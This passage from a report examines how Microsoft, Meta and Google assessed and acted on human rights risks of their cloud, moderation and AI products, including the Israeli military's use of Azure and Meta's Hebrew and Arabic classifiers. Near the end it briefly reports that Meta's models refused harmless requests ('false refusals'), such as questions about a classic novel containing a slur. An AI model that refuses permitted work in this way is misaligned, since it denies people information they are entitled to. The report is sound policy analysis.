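Two years before that cut-off, Microsoft published an HRIA of the cloud and AI services it licenses to police forces and immigration agencies in the United States. The assessment is public in full, unlike either of BSR's studies for Google. (BSR said that no company had fully published a standalone AI assessment, presumably excluding this one because it also covers ordinary cloud services.) But the assessment left out military customers, and Microsoft does not appear to have named any contract or product that it changed as a result. Microsoft cut off the Israeli customer after a newspaper investigation and an inquiry by a different law firm.

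### An assessment in exchange for a withdrawn resolution

In June 2021 the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order that holds Microsoft shares, filed a resolution calling for an independent assessment of the company's work for government agencies. The order cited Microsoft's contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a surveillance system the company had built with New York's police, and its work for the Department of Defense. Microsoft agreed in October to commission a study, and the order withdrew the resolution before the annual meeting in November. The Star's *Microsoft agrees to human rights review in deals with law enforcement, government* (2021) describes the promised study as covering police, immigration enforcement and "unspecified other government agencies".

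Microsoft chose the law firm Foley Hoag. According to Open MIC's *Facing Investor Pressure, Microsoft Agrees to Publish Independent Human Rights Impact Assessment*, the firm would work out the report's structure with Microsoft but keep "editorial control" over its contents. Open MIC, a shareholder advocacy group, had helped write the resolution.

The exchange let Microsoft avoid a public vote, and the shareholders got a published study without having to win a majority. But they gave up the vote before "other government agencies" had been defined, and the term turned out not to include the military.

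### Who took part and what Microsoft excluded

The law firm Foley Hoag worked on *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Microsoft's Enterprise Cloud and AI Technologies* (2023) from March 2022 to April 2023. Its lawyers read Microsoft's policies and internal documents, spent three days at the company's headquarters and interviewed more than fifty people. Eleven were senior Microsoft executives, and the others came from 35 outside organisations, including civil liberties groups, racial justice campaigns and investment firms. Three interviewees were former government officials.

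Microsoft had promised a particular focus on Black, Indigenous and other communities of colour. Foley Hoag heard about their experience from organisations that campaign for them and describes no interviews with people stopped by police or detained by immigration officers, which is a weakness in a human rights impact assessment.

The shareholders had expressly asked for the study to cover military sales. Microsoft's executives replied that this would make it too broad, and that military work involved its own regulations and specialised products. Foley Hoag discussed the exclusion with about twenty representatives of the groups behind the resolution, many of whom were disappointed. Some argued that military and civilian uses were intertwined. Others feared that foreign governments could use Microsoft's military products to commit atrocities.

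Foley Hoag also did not review any specific contract between Microsoft and a government agency, explaining that the contracts were confidential and numerous and that their terms differed. This limited its recommendations. Without reading the New York contract, for instance, it could not tell Microsoft which clause to change or whether the company had the right to suspend the service. Foley Hoag had editorial control over the report's text, but Microsoft had already narrowed its scope.

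### Platforms and custom-built systems

Most of the analysis concerns how closely Microsoft is involved when police abuse its technology. Foley Hoag found no case in which Microsoft itself caused harm. Its assessment of Microsoft's involvement otherwise depended on how much the company had done to shape the product.

| Product | Microsoft's part | Foley Hoag's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform | Licenses general tools on which an agency builds its own applications | At most directly linked to harm, with good arguments on both sides; should reduce the risk anyway |
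| Other developers' policing apps on Azure | Runs the platform and lists some apps as "preferred solutions" | No need to settle the level of responsibility; should reduce the risk anyway |
| Systems tailored for police | Helps to design the product with the force | Directly linked where the system enables abuses, so it has a responsibility to reduce them; whether it contributes is a close question |

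Microsoft's executives described Azure as an "inert" platform, like the materials a city buys to build a bridge. Foley Hoag largely accepted this, comparing Microsoft to a construction company that sells materials to a customer who might build either a warehouse or a detention camp. But it also recorded the opposing argument that Azure gives agencies analytical power they lack the money and skill to develop themselves. Foley Hoag thought the Guiding Principles did not settle the matter, so it advised Microsoft to act as though it had the responsibility.

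New York's Domain Awareness System is the main example of a tailored product. Microsoft developed it with the city's police department, originally for counterterrorism, and announced it in 2012. Officers can use it to watch live camera footage and look up emergency calls, number-plate readings, arrest records and the addresses linked to a person. The police department was to receive 30% of the revenue when Microsoft sold the system to other customers.

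The distinction between the two kinds of product is reasonable. If a police force asked Microsoft's consultants for a tool that ranked residents by suspicion, the consultants would know what they were building and could decline. If the same force rented storage and wrote the tool itself, Microsoft might never hear of it. In an earlier HRIA of AI, in 2018, Microsoft had also found that customisation can increase a company's leverage over a customer.

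A company that contributes to a harm is obliged to help provide a remedy to the victims, but one that is only directly linked to the harm is not. To decide which applied to Microsoft, Foley Hoag compared tailored policing systems with two examples from UN guidance. A company that builds and maintains a detention camp where inmates suffer inhumane treatment may contribute to the harm, while a lender whose borrower evicts communities in breach of agreed standards may be directly linked to it. Foley Hoag placed Microsoft nearer to the lender. The comparison is strained because a lender does not usually help design what the borrower builds.

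### Open MIC's objections

In Open MIC's *Microsoft's 2023 HRIA Misses the Mark on Expectations for the Tech Sector*, the group objects that Foley Hoag ignored the UN human rights office's B-Tech Project, which explains how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies. The project's papers on this question date from 2020 and 2021, before Foley Hoag began work. They list three factors that can make a company a contributor:

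- its decisions made it possible for customers to do harm with the product;
- its design or marketing encouraged harmful use;
- it knew, or should have known, about the risk and did nothing.

Open MIC thinks Foley Hoag might have reached different conclusions if it had applied the factors. Foley Hoag wrote that Microsoft knows police abuses are systematic and severe and that technology could make them easier, which meets half of the third factor. But it also thought Microsoft was taking extensive steps to reduce harm, so the other half is open to dispute. Open MIC is not neutral, because it had campaigned for the study, but Foley Hoag should at least have explained why the factors did not apply.

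Open MIC also rejects the comparison with building materials, mainly because digital technology carries risks of its own. Another problem with the comparison is that a cloud company keeps running its service after the sale and can switch it off, as Microsoft did in the Israeli case, while a steel supplier cannot take its girders back from a finished bridge.

### Twenty-three recommendations

Foley Hoag ended with 23 recommendations, and in 21 of them it asked Microsoft only to "consider" something. The main ones were to:

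- mention Microsoft's human rights statement in contracts with government agencies;
- train agencies engaged in high-risk work before supplying a product;
- keep a database of the due diligence done on high-risk products;
- oversee outside developers whose apps government customers use;
- fund or support remedies where Microsoft's consultants had helped to build a system;
- examine its commercial relationships with military agencies, possibly through another HRIA.

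Foley Hoag came closest to recommending a product restriction when it suggested that Microsoft consider how to prohibit harmful uses of the riskiest new AI technologies, including generative AI, while still allowing beneficial uses. It never advised Microsoft to end a contract, withdraw a product or turn away a type of customer. Earlier in the report, it acknowledged ending a relationship as a last resort. But its recommendation on credible reports of abuse covers only cases where Microsoft "remains committed to conducting business with that agency", for which it proposes training and consultation.

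Foley Hoag reasoned that if Microsoft left the market, a less careful competitor would replace it. Microsoft also believed that, in a democracy with the rule of law, it could influence an agency more as a supplier. Both arguments are plausible, but neither requires such soft recommendations, because a company can stay in the market and still refuse to build a particular feature.

Outsiders would struggle to check whether most of this advice was followed, because a company can consider a proposal and reject it without telling anyone. BSR's advice that Google withhold AI tools from the Israeli military was much easier to compare with the outcome.

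### Little sign of changed contracts or products

The clearest restriction in Foley Hoag's report was already in force, so it did not result from the assessment. Microsoft's Azure terms barred police departments in the United States from using its facial recognition services, and Microsoft could suspend a customer immediately for breaking the rule. Foley Hoag cited this as an example of good practice. Washington's police had also stopped using a system similar to New York's before the report came out.

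Contract wording may be an exception. In 2023 Foley Hoag found no clause that specifically made use of a product conditional on respect for human rights, although one policy forbade customers to "violate the rights of others". In 2026 Microsoft wrote that its contracts prohibit misuse of its services to violate human rights. It may have added new wording since 2023 or been paraphrasing the old clause. Even if the wording is new, Microsoft has not linked it to Foley Hoag's advice.

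Investors who wanted further scrutiny reported in 2025 that Microsoft had not publicly committed to fully carrying out the recommendations or confirmed that it had assessed its military customers. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that ICE tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025. Foley Hoag never advised Microsoft to sell less to ICE, so that growth does not show that Microsoft ignored the assessment. The public evidence supports placing the assessment no higher than new policies or training on the scale of outcomes.

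### The Israeli military's use of Azure

The military relationships that Microsoft kept out of the HRIA came under scrutiny in early 2025, when the *Guardian* and the Associated Press reported that Israel's armed forces had relied on Microsoft's technology during the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to gather more facts. That May, Microsoft (2025) said that the reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms.

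Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. It also could not see the ministry's work on the government cloud, which other companies supply under the Nimbus contract. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore covered only part of the ministry's activity.

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian* published a more precise allegation, from an investigation with *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. According to the briefing *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* (2025), the reporters alleged that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored about 200 million hours of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure, including in data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland. They relied on internal Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence, who said the military had used the recordings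 to help choose targets. The campaign group Ekō, Investor Advocates for Social Justice and two other groups wrote the briefing to win votes for a shareholder proposal, so they had an interest in showing Microsoft at fault.

On 15 August, Microsoft announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consultancy. On 25 September, it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report and had told the ministry that it would disable specified subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. The cut-off came seven weeks after the article and before Covington had finished its work. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, reported that Covington's factual findings had not changed.

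### Evidence from business records

To protect the customer's privacy, the investigators used only Microsoft's own business data, including internal documents, emails and staff messages. Neither Microsoft nor Covington read what the ministry had stored. The business data contained evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

Such records can support an allegation without fully proving it. A bill can show that a customer rents an enormous amount of storage in one country, and an email can show that an engineer believed the files were intercepted calls, but an investigator cannot use either to listen to a recording or trace it to an air strike. Microsoft has not said whether the military used the stored calls to choose targets, and Investor Advocates for Social Justice criticises this omission.

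Microsoft nevertheless acted on this incomplete evidence. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the services had complied with the terms, and the services stayed off. This is a practical way for a cloud company to enforce its rules without reading its customers' files, provided it is willing to act on strong signs of abuse and to expect an explanation from the customer.

### What continued after the cut-off

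Microsoft still supplies the ministry with software, professional services, Azure cloud services and AI services, including language translation, and it helps Israel defend its networks against foreign attacks. Investor Advocates for Social Justice cites at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military. Microsoft has not published how many it disabled, so outsiders cannot work out what share of the business it stopped.

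The recordings probably survived too. Microsoft's summary refers to press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If it did, the people whose calls it had recorded gained little from Microsoft's decision. Foley Hoag had raised the same replacement problem about the police market. The cut-off still counts as a partial withdrawal on the scale of outcomes, because the customer lost services it had been using.

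Microsoft workers, former employees and activists set up an encampment at the company's headquarters in August 2025, and a year later the organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

### The press, the terms and the review

The critics argue that Microsoft's due diligence missed the surveillance and that journalists caused the change. The dates in Microsoft's statements are consistent with this, since its first review cleared the ministry in May and it reversed that conclusion only after the August article. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, credited the *Guardian* with revealing information that the company "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

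Privacy does not fully explain why the first review failed, because the second team also did not look at the customer's files and still found enough to act on. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem* adds that the reporters had used internal Microsoft documents, which the company could have examined itself. The second team's main advantage was probably that it had a precise allegation to investigate. It knew which unit to investigate, what kind of data to ask about and which data centres to check, whereas the first team had a much vaguer question about harm in Gaza.

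Microsoft had earlier warnings. Some organisations that Foley Hoag interviewed had raised reports that Israeli law enforcement was using Azure and Microsoft's surveillance technology. In June 2023, four months before the war began, Foley Hoag suggested reviewing military customers. That review might also have missed Unit 8200, particularly if it had focused on American agencies, but it would have required someone to ask how military customers were using Azure before a newspaper investigated.

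The first argument for Microsoft's system is its contract. The company says it dealt with the ministry on standard commercial terms, which prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, whereas Google had accepted adjusted terms for Nimbus. Microsoft could therefore compare the evidence with a rule that already bound the customer, then disable the services without negotiating a new one. Its lawyers and executives were also prepared to act against a military client during a war.

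As a further example of its controls, Microsoft cited the emergency help it gave the Israeli government to find hostages in the weeks after the attacks of 7 October 2023. It says it approved some requests and refused others, but it has not described those it refused, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it was.

Both readings are partly right. Microsoft had no reliable way of discovering a breach and had just reviewed the customer without finding one, so it would probably have kept the services running if the article hadn't appeared. But the contractual ban and the ability to disable individual subscriptions made it possible to act on the article. Without them, Microsoft might have faced a long dispute with the ministry.

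Nothing here shows that an HRIA led to the cut-off. Foley Hoag's assessment had excluded the military, and Covington investigated whether a customer had broken the rules. An HRIA would have examined wider questions, such as how severely the surveillance had harmed people and whether Microsoft owed them a remedy. Covington's independence is also open to question, because it had worked for Microsoft before and Smith was once a partner at the firm. There is little sign that these ties softened its main finding, since it found evidence against Microsoft's earlier conclusion, but Microsoft has published only its own summary of the work.

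### Five follow-up steps

After the factual inquiry, Microsoft asked Covington how to improve its processes. Microsoft set out five areas of work in June 2026, based on Covington's suggestions and its own:

1. Strengthen the review of national security work before it signs a contract.
2. Check how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. Periodically review its policies on acceptable use and national security, and reconsider which events should trigger extra due diligence.
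4. Give employees clearer guidance on acceptable use and on when to report a concern.
5. Give employees more ways to report concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology.

The review before signing could have the most effect on deployment, because Microsoft can still refuse the work or negotiate limits then. The third step addresses contracts that become more dangerous later, for instance when a war starts. Clearances matter because employees who hold them may learn things they cannot tell their own company, as with the team Google planned for Nimbus. According to the *Guardian*'s sources, some of Microsoft's staff in Israel had served in Unit 8200 and appeared to understand what the project was for.

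Most of this is still a plan. Microsoft says changes to the pre-contract review are well under way, but it does not say who can reject a contract or on what evidence. Investor Advocates for Social Justice complains that the steps have no deadlines, and that the summary does not explain the investigation's methods or mention remedies for the people under surveillance.

In autumn 2025 Microsoft added a section called "Trusted Technology Review" to its Integrity Portal, the website where employees can report misconduct anonymously. Foley Hoag had recommended a very similar change two years earlier, which was to add human rights options to the form on the same portal. Microsoft does not credit that recommendation. It may have helped, but Microsoft introduced the channel only after the scandal.

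Microsoft's new reporting channel is useful only if employees trust it. Investor Advocates for Social Justice says employees had raised the risks since 2024, and that Microsoft fired four workers who took part in protests in 2025. The group thinks the firings may deter others from reporting. Microsoft says its confidentiality and anti-retaliation rules apply to the channel.

### Votes on due diligence

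In 2025, the order that filed the 2021 resolution was the lead filer of another, which asked Microsoft's board to report on how effectively the company's due diligence prevents, finds and deals with customers' misuse of its AI and cloud products. The board opposed the resolution, which received 26.34% of the vote at the annual meeting on 5 December 2025, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. GeekWire reported that Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on voting, had supported it, a rare endorsement for a first-time proposal. Its rival Glass Lewis had recommended a vote against.

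A similar request at Alphabet had received far less support, partly because of the founders' shares. ADL and JLens campaigned against the proposal at Microsoft too. In a press release after the meeting, ADL (2025) said the proposal called for due diligence targeting Israel and was aligned with the boycott movement. The supporters' briefing discussed Israel at length but also covered China, Saudi Arabia and the United States. The request itself was about customers in general.

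A separate proposal at the same meeting, for a report on data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, got over 27% of the vote. Ekō's 2024 proposal for an HRIA on the same subject got about a third. None of these proposals passed.

Investors have filed the due diligence proposal again, as Proposal 5 for the meeting on 8 December 2026, so there is no result yet. The request is unchanged in the text published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based justice group. The filers hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, up from $80 million in 2025 but still a tiny part of a company worth trillions. As with the Alphabet proposals, they are asking only for a report.

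### The generative AI assessment

Microsoft has also carried out an HRIA of generative AI and says it has published an executive summary. That assessment could affect many more people than the police study, because Microsoft sells generative AI to businesses and the public as well as to governments. In its June 2026 account of its human rights work, Microsoft cites the assessment as an example of transparency but does not name any model, feature or sale that it changed, delayed or refused because of the findings.

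Microsoft says it integrates the findings of all its due diligence into its business and tracks whether staff carry them out, but this statement does not link the generative AI assessment to any particular decision. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes a separate internal process in which staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of sensitive uses. Microsoft has also withdrawn emotion recognition, but an HRIA is not known to have caused the withdrawal.

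## Meta's assessments and its content moderation classifiers

Meta has published more about the follow-up to an assessment than Google or Microsoft has. After BSR examined Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine, the company answered each of BSR's 21 recommendations and issued progress reports for three years. One recommendation concerned a classifier, a model that sorts posts into categories such as hostile and not hostile. Meta built the classifier and marked the recommendation complete, but was not running the classifier on Instagram comments when the war in Gaza began in October 2023.

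### Facebook in Myanmar

BSR had already assessed Facebook, as Meta was then called, in Myanmar. In 2016 and 2017, Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. UN investigators reported in 2018 that the government had committed genocide, and documented how officials, soldiers and Buddhist monks had used Facebook to spread fabricated stories about the Rohingya.

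BSR carried out its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) between May and September of that year. Facebook paid for it, and BSR kept editorial control. BSR concluded that before 2018 Facebook had done too little to stop people using its services to incite violence, and Warofka agreed on the company's behalf in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar* (2018). By then the worst of the violence had already happened. Facebook banned Myanmar's army chief in August 2018, before BSR had finished, but Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) links the ban to the release of the UN investigators' preliminary report.

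Latonero and Agarwal (2021), in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI: Learning from Facebook's Failure in Myanmar*, argue that BSR did not adequately assess Facebook's most serious effects in Myanmar. The usual assessment methods come from work in industries such as clothing and mining, and can miss what an algorithm does. Latonero and Agarwal want assessors to examine a system's technical performance and the business model behind it.

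On Facebook, that would include the ranking algorithms that choose which posts people see first. If a monk posted a false story about a Rohingya attack, moderators applying Facebook's rules would decide whether it stayed up, but ranking would help determine whether it reached a few hundred followers or much of the country. An assessor who says little about ranking leaves out much of Facebook's part in the harm.

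BSR's Dunstan Allison-Hope wrote in *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar* that carrying out the recommendations mattered far more than the assessment itself. Meta's later progress reports make it possible to check whether the company carried out BSR's recommendations on Israel and Palestine.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a conflict in which Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel bombed Gaza. Civil society groups wrote to Meta about restrictions on Palestinians' posts and a rise in antisemitic posts. That September the Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, recommended that an outside party examine whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias.

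Meta (2022) says it had started planning a study before the Board asked for one. It commissioned rapid due diligence from BSR instead of a full HRIA so the work could begin sooner. BSR finished in April 2022, and Meta published the report five months later.

BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew, allowing for the number of speakers, and more often left up Hebrew content that broke its rules. This was partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but no working equivalent in Hebrew. A classifier can flag a post before anyone complains about it, so Meta found possible violations at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis.

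BSR thought Meta's Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for Palestinian Arabic than for more common dialects. Meta had trained it on the decisions of human reviewers, and where those reviewers had misunderstood the dialect, the classifier was likely to learn their mistakes. Meta may then have sent flagged posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect.

A wrongful removal could also do lasting damage because Meta gave the user a "strike". Accumulated strikes could make an account harder to find and push its posts lower in other people's feeds, and they stayed in place if the user did not appeal. A journalist in Gaza who had several posts removed over misread slang could therefore have reached fewer people with later reporting.

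Better classifiers would have solved only some of these problems. Meta banned praise of organisations on its list of dangerous groups, which drew on US terrorism designations. Hamas was on the list and also governed Gaza, so Palestinians could break the rule by discussing their own government. In another case, a worker at an outside contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using for one of Islam's holiest mosques.

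BSR called the result unintentional bias and found no evidence that Meta or its staff had set out to harm any group. BSR had no data on how often Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules, so some of the gap in enforcement may reflect different rates of violation. Meta also had no measure of the violations it missed. BSR supplemented the company's figures with interviews and individual cases, which are good evidence that the errors occurred but don't show how much enforcement differed between the two languages.

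Human Rights Watch (2022) and other groups, which had wanted an independent review for years, welcomed the report. Meta said in a footnote to its response that publishing it did not mean accepting BSR's findings.

### Meta's answers to the 21 recommendations

Meta gave each recommendation one of four labels in September 2022. The last column shows their status in June 2025, according to Meta's later updates.

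| Meta's answer in 2022 | Number | Examples | Position in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing | 10 | Working Hebrew classifiers; a study of whether to build an Arabic classifier for particular dialects; checks on hashtag blocklists | 9 implemented, 1 in progress |
| Implementing in part | 4 | More specific explanations of strikes; planning for standby moderators in Arabic and Hebrew | 3 implemented, 1 dropped |
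| Assessing feasibility | 6 | Sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect; tracking hate speech by the group it targets | 4 implemented, 2 dropped |
| No further action | 1 | Paying for public research on counterterrorism law and social media | Not done |

In its final update, Meta (2025) says it "fully implemented" 16 of the 21 recommendations. But in the same document it defines a completed recommendation as one it has carried out fully or partly, and it had promised to carry out three of the 16 only in part. One of those three asked Meta to consult outsiders and publish a statement on how it understands its legal duties concerning terrorist groups. Meta marked it complete after describing its consultations and briefings, but did not point to any such statement.

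Some recommendations were also easy to complete because BSR had asked only for a review. For example, BSR recommended that Meta consider whether to stop banning "praise" of dangerous organisations. Meta (2023) marked this complete in September 2023, after finishing its review but before introducing a new rule, so the old rule still applied when the war began a few weeks later. That December, Human Rights Watch listed flaws in the dangerous organisations policy first among the causes of the censorship it had documented on Meta's platforms.

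Meta then changed the policy in January 2024, replacing "praise" with a narrower ban on "glorification" and allowing more political discussion, including about elections and peace agreements. Meta (2024) also says it stopped giving strikes for some unclear references to listed groups' ideologies or violent events. These changes affected which posts Meta removed and how it punished users, so they went further than a policy statement or a training course. BSR deserves some of the credit, but the Oversight Board and other experts had also pressed Meta on its definitions and penalties.

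### The Hebrew classifier

BSR advised Meta to "continue work on having functioning Hebrew classifiers". As the word "continue" indicates, Meta was already building one. When Meta published the report in September 2022, it announced that it had launched a classifier to find and act on violating content in Hebrew. BSR may have sped up the launch, but Meta would probably have built the classifier anyway.

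Meta cautioned in 2022 that classifiers are harder to keep accurate in less widely spoken languages, because training them takes large amounts of text. A year later it marked the recommendation "Complete", which meant it would give no further updates. It said it was committed to improving its classifiers' accuracy but gave no figures.

On 21 October 2023, two weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, the Wall Street Journal reported in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023) that some of Meta's automated tools lacked enough Hebrew data to work effectively. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) quotes the Journal as reporting that Meta had admitted internally earlier that month that it was not running the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data for it to work properly.

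The Journal's report is credible because the paper had seen internal documents and the explanation matches Meta's own warning from 2022. But the report covers only comments on Instagram. Meta may have been using the classifier on Facebook or on Instagram posts, in which case "complete" was accurate in the sense that the software existed and was in use somewhere. Even so, readers of the September update could not have known about the gap in Instagram comments.

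While Hebrew comments on Instagram went without this check, Meta was tightening its filters for Palestinians. Its software estimates how likely a comment is to be hostile and hides the comment if the estimate reaches a threshold Meta sets. According to the Journal, the threshold was normally 80%, but Meta lowered it to 25% for the Palestinian territories. A Meta manager had said that hateful comments were still getting through, especially from the territories.

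If the software had given an Arabic comment a score of 40%, Instagram would have hidden it under the emergency setting and shown it under the normal one. The Hebrew classifier would not have scored a threatening Hebrew comment under the same photograph at all. A lower threshold catches more real abuse, which may have been a reasonable aim in the days after a massacre, but it also hides more harmless comments. In October 2023 Palestinians had more of their harmless comments hidden, and the imbalance that BSR had found in 2021 recurred in Instagram's comments.

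7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group that works with Meta, told The Intercept that the Hebrew classifier seemed "very ineffective". The group had received hundreds of reports of Hebrew incitement still online. Those reports show that Meta missed a lot of content, but not what share it caught.

In August 2024, The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* reported that Meta did not check the accuracy of its Hebrew moderation the same way it checked its Arabic moderation. Meta replied that it had several systems for measuring Hebrew accuracy, including Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors (reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Israel/OPT*).

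Meta does not discuss the classifier again in either of its later updates, or say whether it ever began using it on Instagram comments. In the 2024 update, Meta says it added moderation resources for Hebrew after the October attack, which could have made up for some of what the software missed.

### Completed tasks and working software

Meta accepted the recommendation and built the classifier, but Instagram users would benefit only if the software checked their comments and judged them accurately. Meta's updates record whether it finished a task, but under Principle 20 of the UN Guiding Principles, a company should also track whether its response to a harm is working.

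Meta would need to publish two figures for both Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic before outsiders could judge whether it had corrected the imbalance in its classifiers. One is the share of flagged comments that break the rules, and the other is the share of all rule-breaking comments that the classifier flags. If the Hebrew classifier flagged 100 comments and 90 of them were hostile, it would look very accurate, but if users had posted 1,000 hostile comments that day, it would have missed 910 of them. In *Israel and Palestine*, ARTICLE 19 asks Meta for accuracy figures on the changes it has made.

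BSR also recommended that Meta track how much content attacked particular groups, such as Jews, Muslims or Arabs, which would have helped here. Meta objected at first that this was hard to measure and could involve profiling people. It tested one method, then abandoned the work in 2025, citing limited resources and the need to prioritise wider policy changes. Manushya Foundation's *Meta's Yet Another PR Stunt* argues that "choosing not to measure means choosing not to know". The privacy concern was fair, but it was not the reason Meta gave for abandoning the work.

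The best example of a changed system is the routing of Arabic posts. In 2022, Meta agreed only to assess whether it could send posts to reviewers who knew the right dialect. After studying two years of data, it decided that this would make moderation of the most serious content more precise. In November 2024, it launched a system that identifies a post's likely dialect and sends the post to moderators who probably understand it. Meta has also used the system for Sudan, which BSR's study did not cover.

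Meta was already exploring dialect routing when BSR recommended it, so BSR was not solely responsible for the change. Still, Meta's updates show the recommendation moving from a feasibility study to software in use, so it counts as a change of design on the scale of outcomes. Meta "expects" the system to reduce errors, but it has not published error rates from before and after the launch. The launch came more than two years after the recommendation and more than a year into the war.

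Meta's later policies may have made the Hebrew classifier less important. In January 2025 the company announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and very serious content, that it would wait for user reports before acting on lesser violations, and that it would generally require much higher confidence before its software removed anything. These changes should reduce wrongful removals, which BSR had found to be a particular problem in Arabic, but Meta probably also misses more hostile speech in both languages as a result.

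Meta (2026) says it may still search for hateful content proactively in countries in crisis, and gives Libya as an example. It also says it assessed the risks of the January changes in advance and considered safeguards such as user reports. It does not say that the assessment led it to revise any of those changes.

### Generative AI in the latest reports

Meta says much less about individual decisions when it reports on generative AI. In its human rights report for 2024, Meta (2025) says it brought its Meta AI assistant to more than 40 additional countries that year. Before launching in each country and language, it evaluated the human rights risks and did red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful answers.

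But the report's AI chapter does not name any country where Meta delayed the assistant, or any feature it removed, because of what its tests found. With so many launches, the tests probably changed something. The omission may reflect how Meta writes these reports more than what its teams did, but outsiders get a description of the process without its results.

The clearest change in that chapter is that Meta loosened a restriction to reduce "false refusals", cases in which its models declined harmless requests, such as a question about a classic novel that contains a slur. Meta justified this on the human rights grounds of freedom of expression and access to information, but it did not attribute the change to an assessment.

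The decision to release matters more for Meta's open models than for its assistant, because people can run a downloaded model offline and Meta can't withdraw it if an assessment later finds a serious problem. Developers had downloaded the Llama models more than 650 million times by the end of 2024. Meta presents offline use as a protection against censorship, since people can keep running a model whatever a government later demands.

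Meta's human rights report for 2023, published in 2024, had a section on human rights impact assessments. The reports for 2024 and 2025 have no such section. SMEX, a digital rights group, called the report for 2024 superficial and in many ways outdated, because it appeared almost a year after Meta's January 2025 policy changes and did not cover them. Meta has also been automating its internal risk reviews.

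The report for 2025 covers the release of Llama 4 and a standalone Meta AI app. It still relies on a company-wide human rights risk assessment from 2022, before Meta had released any Llama model. The report also describes Meta's Frontier AI Framework, a procedure for deciding whether to release a model. The framework concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, so a model could pass it and still raise privacy or discrimination problems. Meta does not mention any model it held back or changed under the framework.

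WhatsApp offers the closest thing to a link between an assessment and the design of an AI product. Meta built a system called Private Processing, which lets Meta AI summarise people's messages in a secure cloud where, Meta says, neither it nor WhatsApp can read them. The report refers readers to due diligence on the human rights benefits of encryption, which predates the product and also supports keeping messages private, but Meta does not say that it was the reason for the design.

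## Internal company reviews that refused or withdrew AI products

The clearest refusals have come from internal product reviews rather than HRIAs. In these reviews, employees examine a proposed product or sale before the company commits to it. They consider human rights along with bias, physical safety and whether the technology works. Companies rarely publish these reviews, so outsiders depend mostly on interviews with the executives who run them and on case studies the companies choose to release.

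### How Google reviews a product

Google built its review around the AI Principles it adopted in 2018. An undated outline from Google describes four steps:

1. Intake: any team can ask for advice, and the reviewers also look through upcoming research papers and product ideas. They decide which principles apply.
2. Analysis: they weigh the scale and scope of the likely benefits and harms, consult colleagues who specialise in privacy, security or fairness, and apply precedents from earlier cases, much as a court would.
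3. Adjustment: they recommend technical tests and changes to the product, sometimes after consulting outsiders such as BSR.
4. Decision: they decide whether Google should pursue the product. If the question could affect several products, a council of senior executives decides instead, and its ruling can become a precedent.

On paper, the reviewers can stop a single product and the executives can stop a whole category, but the outline includes no requirement that every product be approved before launch.

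*At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’* (Kahn, 2022) describes two committees within Google's cloud division. Iced Tea examined general tools that many customers might use, while Lemonaid examined systems that a particular customer wanted Google to build. One proposed tool would have checked whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. Andrew Moore, who ran the division's AI work, asked whether managers could also use it to obstruct a union, or a repressive government could use it to track dissidents. These possible uses made Google wary of developing the tool.

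### How Microsoft reviews a product

Microsoft's process starts with an impact assessment form, which each product team completes under the Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for building AI. Microsoft (2022) recommends doing this at the earliest design stage. The form covers the system's purpose, where it will operate, whom it could affect and how it could harm them. The product team fills it in itself, whereas a human rights impact assessment usually involves an outside assessor.

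The team must also check the system against two lists, and Microsoft requires it to repeat the check at least once a year. One list contains restricted uses, which carry specific limits. The other defines sensitive uses, which the team must report to the company's Office of Responsible AI. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), a use is sensitive if the system's foreseeable use or misuse could:

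- seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, such as access to healthcare;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury;
- restrict someone's human rights, as cameras in public spaces might restrict freedom of assembly.

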